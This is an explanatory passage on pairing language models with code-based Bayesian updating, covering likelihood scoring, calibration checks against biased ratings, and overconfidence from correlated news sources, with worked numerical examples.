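Code can control how much a belief changes if the model supplies likelihoods. *CA-BED* (2026) does this for conversations such as the game 20 Questions. For each possible solution, the model estimates how probable the latest answer would be if that solution were correct, and code applies Bayes' rule. An ambiguous answer then makes a solution less probable without eliminating it, so a later answer can raise its probability again.

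*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) similarly divides the work between a language model and a separate module. The language model scores how well the conversation fits each of six possible rankings of the other side's priorities, and the module updates the probability of each ranking. Anyone can then check the system's beliefs after each turn.

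Qiu and colleagues also found that flight choices were generally better when models rated a user's preferences and code chose a flight from the ratings than when models recommended flights directly. But dividing the work this way requires a problem simple enough to write as code. Explicit Bayesian updates also made Murphy's forecasting agent less accurate.

Correct arithmetic still produces the wrong credence if the likelihoods are biased. Suppose a system is 0.90 confident in a date, and three independent reports contradict it, each four times as likely if the date is wrong as if it is right. Its credence should fall to 0.12. If the model explains away each report and assigns it a ratio of only 1.5 to one, the code will return 0.73. Rationalisation is harder to notice in the likelihoods than in the conclusion because the calculation looks rigorous.

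As a precaution, the designer can ask for likelihoods in a fresh conversation that doesn't reveal which date the system favours. They can also swap the two dates and see whether the ratings change.

A log of past ratings provides a stronger check. Suppose it contains 200 statements that the system held at 0.50 until a report contradicted each one, and the model rated every report at four to one. If those ratings were right, about 80% of the statements should prove false. If only 60% do, the reports should have been rated at 1.5 to one, and the code can use that figure for similar reports. The check works only if the truth of enough statements later becomes known, and the correction may not carry over to new kinds of sources.

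#### Reports with the same origin

Code that multiplies likelihoods must also account for any dependence between reports. *CA-BED* assumes that all reports are independent given the correct solution. *ANCHOR* (2026) proves that reports with a shared hidden cause can violate this assumption and make the system overconfident.

Suppose two newspapers base their stories on the same news agency. The agency is right 80% of the time, and each newspaper independently reports the agency's conclusion correctly 90% of the time. If both stories contradict a claim in which an AI system has 0.90 credence, that credence should fall to 0.70. Treating the two stories as independent evidence would lower it to 0.53.

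Deleting identical pages would not prevent this mistake, because the two newspapers may have worded their stories differently. If the system traces the stories to the agency, no number of newspapers repeating the agency's conclusion can lower the credence below 0.69, the correct figure after hearing from the agency directly.
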